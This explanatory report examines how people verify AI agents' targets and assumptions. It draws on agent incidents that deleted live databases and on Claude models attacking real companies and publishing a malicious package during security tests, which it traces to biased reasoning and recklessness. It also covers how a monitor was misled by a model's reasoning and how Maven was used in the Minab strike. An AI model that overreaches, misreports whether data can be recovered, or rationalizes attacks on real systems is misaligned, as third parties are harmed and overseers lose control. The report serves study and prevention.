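# Human verification of AI agents' targets and assumptions

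## What does it mean to verify an agent's target or assumptions?

Human verification of an AI agent's targets and assumptions means that a person checks what the agent takes to be true about a situation, as well as whether it may act at all. This has become a practical problem because companies and armed forces now let AI systems run commands, change accounts, probe networks and propose targets for attack. Such a system can follow every rule its owner wrote and still do harm because it confused one machine with another or relied on something untrue. An agent's "beliefs" here are the information its next step depends on, so calling one false requires no theory of machine minds.

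### Agents and what they may do

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are agents that write and run software. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 developers who work with agents, similarly defines a software agent as one that plans and acts on its own to reach a user's goal. This definition excludes programs that only auto-complete code.

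A chatbot in the narrow sense only returns text. Someone who asks one how to delete a database has to run the command it gives them before anything happens. An agent runs the command itself, so a person has a chance to stop a wrong command only if someone has arranged for that.

For example, an administrator at an online shop might give an agent full admin rights over the company's servers and type "remove the old test database". One of the several databases on them, orders-old, sounds like the one to delete, but the shop's refund program still reads from it every day. The administrator means a different database, trial-2.

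Permission is what the software lets the agent do, which here is almost anything. Authorization is what a person with the right to decide has agreed the agent may do, which here is the removal of one database. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, similarly distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it may take with them, though they use "permission" for a single rule in a policy. An authorization also has a scope, which is the systems, people, data and actions it covers. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the boundary into data, tools, the extent of the task and how long the authority lasts. The time limit is easy to overlook. An administrator who agrees to a cleanup on Tuesday has not agreed to a second one on Friday, although the agent's password may work on both days.

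Permission can end up much wider than authorization without anyone intending it. At the software company PocketOS, a coding agent deleted the live database and its backups using a token, a kind of password for programs. The token was meant for a narrow use, but Techzine reported that it carried broad permissions at the company's cloud provider.

A login also doesn't establish what an agent may do. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala describes testing an office assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself instead of filing a request. This is one practitioner's anecdote, but his point also applies to the shop, where the administrator's login is genuine whichever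 database is deleted.

### What the agent can get wrong

The target of an action is the system, account, file, person or place that the action should affect. (The US armed forces use the term target vetting for a review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate.) The shop's agent has to turn the phrase "old test database" into one exact name, and it picks orders-old because that name contains "old". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

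A threat assessment is a judgement that someone or something is hostile or dangerous, used as a reason to act. While preparing the deletion, the shop's agent finds that an unfamiliar address connects to orders-old every few minutes. It classes the address as an intruder and blocks it, but the address belongs to the refund program.

A background assumption is a belief about the situation that the agent acts on without testing. The shop's agent, for example, assumes that a backup exists and goes ahead. An assumption can also be much broader, such as the belief that a whole network is a simulation. That belief contributed to Claude models breaking into real organizations' systems during tests in 2026.

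A permission check catches none of these errors. It compares the caller's identity, the operation and the resource with a list of rules. The command to delete orders-old passes because the caller has administrator rights and administrators may delete databases. A command to delete trial-2 would pass for the same reason, and no rule records which of the two the administrator meant. The block on the address also passes, because the rule covers who may block addresses, not which addresses are hostile. The check can't catch the assumption about the backup either, because no command mentions the backup and the assumption's only effect is that the agent doesn't make a copy first.

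Fixed rules work poorly here because an action's safety can depend on context the rules don't cover. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to delete all .tmp files in a project directory. Whether that is safe depends on how the user has built the project and works with it, and a list of forbidden commands doesn't include that information.

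Narrower permissions help with part of the problem. If the administrator had given the agent a credential that worked only on databases labeled "test", the attempt on orders-old would have failed. But a person would have had to work out beforehand which databases were tests, so the verification would only happen earlier, and a database wrongly labeled "test" would still be accessible. Each program that handles the restriction must also preserve it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to one recipient, Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a general credential for sending mail. The mail service correctly validates that credential but lacks the information it would need to refuse a message to Bob.

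Verifying a target or an assumption therefore means checking the agent's belief against evidence other than the agent's own account. For orders-old, the evidence might be a list of the programs that have read from it this week. For the suspicious address, it might be the company's register of its machines. For the backup, it might be the result of trying to restore it.

False beliefs differ from overreach, which is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) builds its experiment on the line between an assigned task and additional actions outside it. Anthropic's engineers contrast two sorts of failure. An overeager agent understands the goal and takes liberties in pursuing it, for example by using a password it happened to find. An agent that makes an "honest mistake" misjudges what its action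 will reach, for example by treating a shared resource as a test one. (Their list of dangers also includes instructions that an attacker has planted, and a model with goals of its own, which they said they did not currently see in practice.)

An agent that overreaches and one that acts on a false belief can look identical from the outside. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent stayed within its permissions, and we can't tell from this account alone whether it misread the request or went past it. Overreach calls for firmer limits, whereas correcting a false belief requires someone to look up a fact.

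### Task, operation and outcome

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, separates three levels at which a person might authorize an agent:

- The task is a goal in ordinary words: "remove the old test database".
- The operation is a single step, such as the command that deletes orders-old.
- The outcome is the state of the world at the end. The administrator's wish would run something like "the test data are gone, the shop still works, and we could undo this if we had to". Nobody typed that sentence.

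Huang argues that safeguards mostly apply to operations, while harm accumulates in outcomes. A log can therefore contain dozens of approvals without showing where they were leading. The piece is a student essay that retells incidents from other accounts, so it offers an argument and a useful vocabulary more than evidence.

Suppose the shop's agent asks before every step. It asks to list the databases, which is harmless. It asks to block an unfamiliar connection, which looks like sensible caution. It asks to delete some old snapshots to save on storage, which companies do routinely. Then it asks to delete orders-old. An administrator who looks at each request alone could approve all of them. The last request looks safer than it is because the blocked connection was the refund program's, and without it nothing connects to the database, which now appears to be out of use. The administrator has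 then approved the loss of both the live data and the copies without ever being asked about losing both.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes local violations from cumulative ones. A local violation is evident from the proposed action itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. A cumulative violation is evident only when the action is considered together with earlier steps. Highlighting the recipient in a prompt is enough to expose the prohibited transfer, but no highlighting in the shop's fourth request would have exposed the previous three. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two others, each with a limit of one item, and the user can end up with two items even though both agents respect their limit. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude more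 generally that a sequence of individually authorized actions can violate the policy as a whole.

A real accident in February 2026 resembles the shop's. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code destroyed his course platform. He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure using a state file, its record of what exists. He had changed computers and left that file behind, so Terraform started building everything a second time. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer and didn't notice when the agent replaced the current file with it. The agent then proposed running Terraform's destroy command, since Terraform had created the resources to be removed. Grigorev found this logical and let it run, but the state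 file now described the real platform, so the command deleted it. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a setup mistake that confused what was real with what was safe to delete. Grigorev had stated the right task and had a plausible reason to approve the command.

His backups illustrate an untested assumption even better. He expected to find nightly snapshots, and Amazon's event log did list one from that morning, but the destroy command had deleted the snapshots along with the database. If he had checked for a backup shortly beforehand, he would probably have found one, but he needed to check whether it would survive the deletion.

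One response is to make people authorize outcomes. Huang adopts the idea, from a Google DeepMind proposal, that an instruction without a formally specified outcome is a licence and not a task. That seems too demanding for most work. Wang and colleagues point out that new sub-goals emerge while an agent works, and that a user cannot specify in advance every permission it will need. Even a simple outcome like "the shop still works" is very hard to write out in full. Most people will go on authorizing tasks without stating the outcome, so getting the outcome they want will depend heavily on the beliefs that connect it to the task.

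### Before, during and after

A person can check an agent before it acts, supervise it with the power to stop it, or review its work afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers doing all three, and divided what developers do before the agent acts into setting limits and planning with the agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5% of respondents said they constrain agents beforehand, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop them when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. These figures are self-reported, and many respondents evidently use more than one of these methods.

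The usual check before an action is an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. Some products now replace the person with an automated reviewer, a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces such a reviewer as the standard setting on several of its plans. Only a check beforehand can entirely prevent the loss from an irreversible deletion, and only if the person or automated reviewer can see the belief behind the command as well as the command itself. A person asked "Delete orders-old?" is likely to approve, but would probably hesitate if the prompt added that the refund program had read orders-old four minutes ago.

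Supervision requires enough time to react. An AI agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Supervision also requires a reliable way to stop the agent. Huang retells the case of a researcher at Meta whose agent began mass-deleting her email and continued despite several stop commands until she terminated the process. Even a working stop may come too late to prevent an action. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted to another service.

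People who review an action afterwards can find the mistake and sometimes repair it. The shop can restore orders-old if a copy survives, but nobody can recall data that an agent has sent to an outsider. Grigorev got his database back after about 24 hours because Amazon's support staff found a snapshot he could not see. PocketOS also recovered its data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Both recoveries depended on the cloud provider, and neither owner had arranged for them.

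The value of each check depends on the attention of the person doing it. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval. For example, an administrator may approve the fortieth prompt of the day without reading it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It can affect even someone who is rested and reading carefully, such as an administrator who reads the agent's note "backup confirmed" and accepts it without checking the backup.

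## What happens when an agent acts on a false belief about its target?

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic uses these exercises to learn how good a model is at hacking before release, so it ran these models without the safeguards that block such work in its public products. Anthropic first described the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, revises that account in important ways.

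Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, had an open internet connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope, so the models had no stated boundary to limit the damage if they acted on this false belief.

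Anthropic found the incidents only because it searched for them. After OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that had led to unauthorized access. Two of the three affected organizations had not detected anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings.

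### A real company with a fictional company's name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a chat application at a fictional company. Irregular had picked a company name that matched a live website's domain. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company, found the real company and broke in. It downloaded user records, deleted a user's account and continued until the company's system stopped responding. In three other runs, the model made the same mistake about the same company. Anthropic considered this incident's impact the most serious of the three because the runs reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

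Soon after finding the site, the model wrote that it was a real website, and later that the 433 people in the database were real users. But it mistakenly believed it was authorized to act on the site, reasoning that the site must belong to the exercise because the name matched and the test machine could reach it. Even if the open connection counted as permission to reach the site, it didn't authorize the model to act on it.

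Anthropic's researchers later replayed the run and interrupted it with questions. The model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorization to access the system. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

They also used resampling, which means editing the transcript and re-running the model from that point. Without edits, the model went on to use or attack the real site in about 69% of re-runs. Adding a registration record that showed a years-old business made almost no difference (67%). A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. More evidence that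 the company was real couldn't help much because the model already believed it was. The model needed to ask about authorization, which it did unprompted in only 1.5% of re-runs.

### A real registry mistaken for a simulated one

During its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for the fictional company's new developers to install a certain software package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software. The model reasoned that if it published a malicious package under that name, the company's simulated machines would install it.

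The model had published the package to the real PyPI registry. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database. According to Anthropic, the model had no information about this firm when it published the package.

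Unlike Opus 4.7, this model was wrong about whether the target was real. Early on, it wrote that the registry's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet", and in its next step it noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognize the authorities behind the sites' security certificates, although these were genuine. The systems also gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging.

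The model later had plenty of reasons to reconsider. To open an account on the registry, it had to find an email address and a phone number, and it even tried to get money to pay for the number. Anthropic remarks that a human participant would probably have realized by then that this was no longer an exercise. When the security firms' systems began installing the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

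The model could recognize this evidence in other circumstances. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from the run one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly made that judgment for about 1%. When answering questions inserted shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of replies. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero. The evidence hadn't weakened in the meantime, so starting on the plan seems to have made the model worse at judging it.

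Anthropic also tried giving the model better evidence just before it committed to acting. Adding genuine certificate details and similar cues raised the share of re-runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. Only a line stating that the host was live on the public internet reliably stopped the upload by its original route. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of re-runs.

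### A search for a target that had shut down

The third model was an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model searched for the machine and ended up on the open internet.

Anthropic reports that the model reasoned at great length and ran tests to find out whether the internet was real. Websites had genuine security certificates, but a well-known public storage site seemed to be missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. When separate copies of the model judged the same results one at a time, they took 66% of them as signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original run.

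The model then scanned about 9,000 targets. It assumed the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants, and it broke into one company's systems. Later it recognized the name of a real company, decided the system was out of scope and stopped without anyone telling it to.

In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. But when its researchers re-ran the model from the moment of recognition, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It might have stopped later, as they note, but nobody could have relied on it to stop by a particular point. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a made-up one, the model never stopped within ten actions.

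Letting the model quit worked much better. When the researchers changed its instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up in every re-run within four turns of finding its target gone. In the original run it didn't have that option, and could continue only if it found a target it could regard as legitimate.

### The incident the first review missed

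An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had been in a similar position in January 2026. It accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognized that it could no longer finish and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. It tried to abort seven more times over the rest of the run.

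In between, it broke into a machine belonging to an unrelated third party, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. It never described its surroundings as a simulation. It thought the machines were part of the exercise, and only about 1% of its reasoning steps raised the possibility that they weren't.

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic missed a separate batch of transcripts in its first review and found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. It reported no other case of similar or worse severity.

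In October the company disclosed some milder cases. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, by Ghaffary, describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

### What a person could have checked

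Searching for the fictional company's name before the exercise began would have taken a few minutes and revealed the live website. This would have protected the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, but it wouldn't have prevented the other incidents, which didn't depend on a shared name.

Testing the network would have covered all four. Someone could have tried to open an outside website by each route available from the test machines. Anthropic lists validating internet access among the measures that it or Irregular could have taken. Nobody did this thoroughly, probably because both companies thought they already knew the answer. The models' belief had to be checked against the network itself, because it came from the written instructions, and a reviewer who compared the two would have found that they agreed.

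The prompts could also have explained which systems were in and out of scope. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if they had. Kok Tin Gan, co-founder of the security firm NyxLab, makes a similar point in an interview for *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). He says people who give an AI only a goal and let it choose the method shouldn't be surprised when it goes outside the scope they had in mind.

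Anthropic's later experiments suggest that a sentence about scope has a limited effect. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. These re-runs started in the middle of an attack, so a rule stated at the outset might work better. However, the Mythos 5 run lasted almost 1,900 actions, and the effect of an opening rule could weaken over a run that long.

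Finally, someone could have read the logs while the tests were running. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 spent more than a thousand actions trying to get its package published, so an observer would have had many chances to ask why a sealed exercise involved a search for phone numbers. The Opus 4.6 log contained eight attempts to abort, a clear sign that a human should step in. Opus 4.7 gave much less warning. In the run that Anthropic analyzed, it went from finding the real company to obtaining its users' email addresses in about 45 actions.

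An observer would have had to focus more on the models' actions than on their explanations. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the model's reasoning, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify the actions as permitted. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. A person reading the same log could easily make the same mistake.

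### Was this an operational failure?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. The case for this view is reasonable. A normally reliable source had told the models that there was no internet access. Hacking was their assigned task, and Anthropic saw no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own. A properly sealed network would have prevented all of the harm.

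Opus 4.7 is hard to fit into this account. It recognized that the company was real in all four runs but never stopped. According to Anthropic, the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge, so it was still acting on a false belief. But this belief had much weaker support than its belief that it was offline, which Anthropic had told it. Nobody had told it that a real business had agreed to an attack. The model could also see the problem as soon as someone asked who had given permission. We would expect a human security tester who found strangers' records on the screen to stop and ask that question unprompted.

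By September, Anthropic had largely abandoned its first view. It said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now sees two forms of misalignment in the incidents: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. (According to a list by the critic Nathan Calvin, which thezvi relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company had also told Congress that the misconfiguration was the best explanation, and later walked this back.)

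Anthropic is most worried about Mythos 5, even though Opus 4.7 openly accepted that its target was real. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 fully believed its own claim that the environment was simulated. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity found signs of "this is real" in 19% of the actions in which it called the environment simulated. Those tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

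I think the two descriptions are compatible. The open connection explains how the models could reach real systems, and the biased reasoning explains why so much contrary evidence had little effect.

A person checking an agent's assumptions can correct a belief that rests on missing information by supplying it. If the agent keeps returning to a belief because it lets the task continue, the person may need to firmly tell the agent to stop.

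The July report also noted that only the newest of the three models stopped, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. That warning was justified, because the models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and two of the three incidents were single runs. Anthropic later put several models through the same simulated exercise, in which the only solution was out of scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for the older Opus 4.7 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. These figures also call for caution, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, and models that decided they were in a simulation were correct.

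In the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and then got into Hugging Face's systems. They crossed a real boundary, whereas the Claude models went through a connection that someone had left open. Checking the target's name or correcting a mistaken belief about the network would not have addressed the Hugging Face breach.

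### Outside reviews

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in how people see the incidents. It signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. No findings appear to have been public by early November 2026. METR did publish other work on the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on that risk report. On November 5, METR published a study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, which is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

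The closest thing to an outside check is a separate set of tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to persuade the owner to accept it, but the attempt failed.

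The institute's researchers also found that the model often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated. When they made it explicit that a real person was on the other side, the rate of attacks didn't fall. Anthropic, by contrast, found that a blunt statement about the live internet stopped the package upload. The settings differed, so both results may hold, but together they make it risky to assume that an agent will stop once someone tells it the truth.

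### Ordinary business cases

Agents have also destroyed things when nobody had asked them to attack anything. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which offers online programming tools. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The deletion was overreach. The false belief came afterwards, when the agent told him that he couldn't restore the data. He tried, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

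The other case involves Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and its coding agent Kiro. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro change a system the previous December, and that the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment. A 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon publicly disputed the newspaper's interpretation. It said the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual changes. It also said the interruption affected a single service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one region.

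Amazon's argument resembles Anthropic's first account of its own incidents, and Amazon is right that narrower access would have prevented the interruption. But broad access only explains why the agent was able to delete the environment, not why deletion looked like a suitable repair for a system that customers were using. A second engineer could have questioned that choice before the command ran. Amazon said that it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

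## How can a wrong target pass through human review?

Amazon's peer-review rule puts a second person between an agent and a live system. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, the US military struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It had many more people than Amazon's rule requires between a proposed target and a missile, but none of them stopped a false belief about the building from leading to the strike. People ran the targeting process with support from AI software, and no agent selected the school and fired on it by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American campaign, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

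### The strike and the evidence about it

Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during the morning session. A Bloomberg investigation, summarized in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, counted two missiles, while Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* counts three. The missiles probably landed where the military had aimed them, so the mistake was in the choice of building. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence* reports that the only places hit within five kilometers over three days were the school and at least six buildings in the neighboring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

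Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead, many of them children. Bloomberg reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. In April, the prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026).

The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the findings back until after the November elections at the earliest. Officials had considered the investigation nearly complete for months, according to the Bloomberg story as carried by The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, though a Pentagon official said it was still going on. The findings were apparently still unpublished on November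 22, when 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which draws on The Atlantic, noted that the causes of the strike had not been disclosed.

Almost everything the public knows about the investigation therefore comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. The satellite images and videos are firmer evidence, since outsiders can examine them.

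### From a database entry to an approved target

A fixed site such as a naval base normally goes through several stages before the US military attacks it:

1. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy locations. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it up to date, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*.
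2. Analysts develop an entry into a target. US doctrine requires them to confirm that the place is a lawful military objective and to check its current status against all available intelligence, instead of just accepting the label in the database.
3. Target vetting, the review of the underlying intelligence, may follow.
4. Military lawyers review the target and a commander approves it. This is usually a three-star officer, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive.
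5. Reviewers look over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that if they notice anything odd, they would normally ask for software to compare satellite images for changes.

Of these stages, vetting is the most direct check of whether a building is what its record describes. It is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation.

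Under military doctrine, intelligence officers should also update old DIA data with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which examines satellite pictures, The New York Times (2026) reported. Following this rule should have caught the error, but officials told the newspaper that people sometimes skip this verification in the opening days of a war.

### How the school stayed on the list

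The military label was once correct, because the building belonged to the IRGC naval base next door. A fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to the Times' analysis of satellite images. The watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Google Earth showed a play area as early as 2017.

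People briefed on the preliminary finding told the Times in March that the DIA still labeled the building a military target when it passed the data to Centcom, where officers used the data to create the coordinates for the strike. It is less clear what kind of military site the reviewers thought it was. One person familiar with the strike told the Post that the military had identified the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the area but couldn't tell whether the military had confused the building with the depot.

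In 2019, a US intelligence analyst recorded the change in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Analysts reviewed the building several times, according to the Los Angeles Times, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Someone would have had to find the 2019 note and copy the correction into the database for it to affect the strike.

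The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite pictures that didn't show the school. But pictures that old would date from about 2019, and a commercial image from 2018 already showed the painted walls and a soccer pitch. The military's pictures may have been older than reported or too coarse, or they may have shown these features when nobody was looking for a school. A newer image would have solved the first two problems but might not have solved the last.

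Neglect of the database seems to have been routine. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite a former DIA analyst, featured in a Sky documentary, who said that internal rules required analysts to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said that updates were far behind schedule, and that leaders had heard the warnings and considered the level of maintenance acceptable. This is one man's allegation, but it fits other reporting. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI targeting work, said that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

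It was also unclear who was responsible for correcting this entry. A person familiar with the process told the Post that it was probably either Centcom's intelligence staff or the DIA.

Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody outside the investigation knows whether the school went through the optional vetting process. One former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Making vetting compulsory would be an obvious improvement if Centcom skipped it, but a compulsory rule would have changed nothing if Centcom vetted the school and approved it anyway. In that case, the investigators would need to find out what evidence the vetters looked at.

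The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists, who look for risks to civilians in planned operations, might have asked different questions. Officials told Bloomberg that Hegseth had cut this staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team had gone from ten to one. No specialist reviewed the Minab site. The rules didn't require such a review, so even a full team might not have looked at this building among more than a thousand.

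There may have been one last chance to catch the mistake after the first missile. According to Just Security, the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room and began calling parents, and a second missile then hit that room. A father waiting outside told the Post that he heard two more blasts within five or ten seconds of the first. If minutes passed between missiles, someone might have reassessed the target, but there was no time for that if the father heard the whole attack.

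### What Maven and Claude reportedly did

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images and intercepted communications, into a single picture for commanders. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 and used image recognition to sort through drone footage. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven has included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven replaces the eight or nine systems commanders used to consult. They can now go from identifying a target to choosing how to attack it within one program.

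Accounts differ on how Maven and Claude help select targets. According to the Post, Maven suggested targets for the Iran campaign, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The Times reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets. Albergotti describes an even smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarizes documents. He adds that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound would have been on a list that people had compiled over decades.

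These descriptions are compatible if Maven didn't discover the school. Bloomberg's sources said that the site went into Maven with its old classification, alongside other potential targets, and that Maven recommended it for the first day. On that account, Maven prioritized a target that was already wrong. A former senior defense official told the Post he would be surprised if the site hadn't already been on a target list. However, planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, and the Post couldn't establish whether the school was one of them.

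According to NDTV's summary, Maven now dominates the process from the first intelligence inputs to the later stages of review. Someone who checks a recommendation in the system that produced it will tend to see the same data the system used, unless they deliberately look elsewhere.

### Human error, reliance on AI, or speed?

The earliest reports attributed the error to people. In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and blamed ordinary human failings in wartime. Albergotti's sources agreed a week later. He argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because a closer analysis of the images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Reuters found that the school had a website, and a scan of Iranian business listings also turned it up.

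That argument shows that software could have helped, but not how the software in use affected the reviewers. Albergotti relied on former military officials and people familiar with "aspects of the bombing campaign", and the investigation was only weeks old.

Bloomberg later spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, also anonymous. They said investigators had found that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven, with some expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg couldn't establish why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

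Both Palantir and the officials could be right, because Maven may have worked as the contract required while its users believed that it was doing an additional check. If so, the reviewers also had a false background assumption, which gave them a reason not to check for themselves. Palantir has reportedly since added a function that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that might disqualify it, which suggests that Maven previously lacked such a check or did it poorly.

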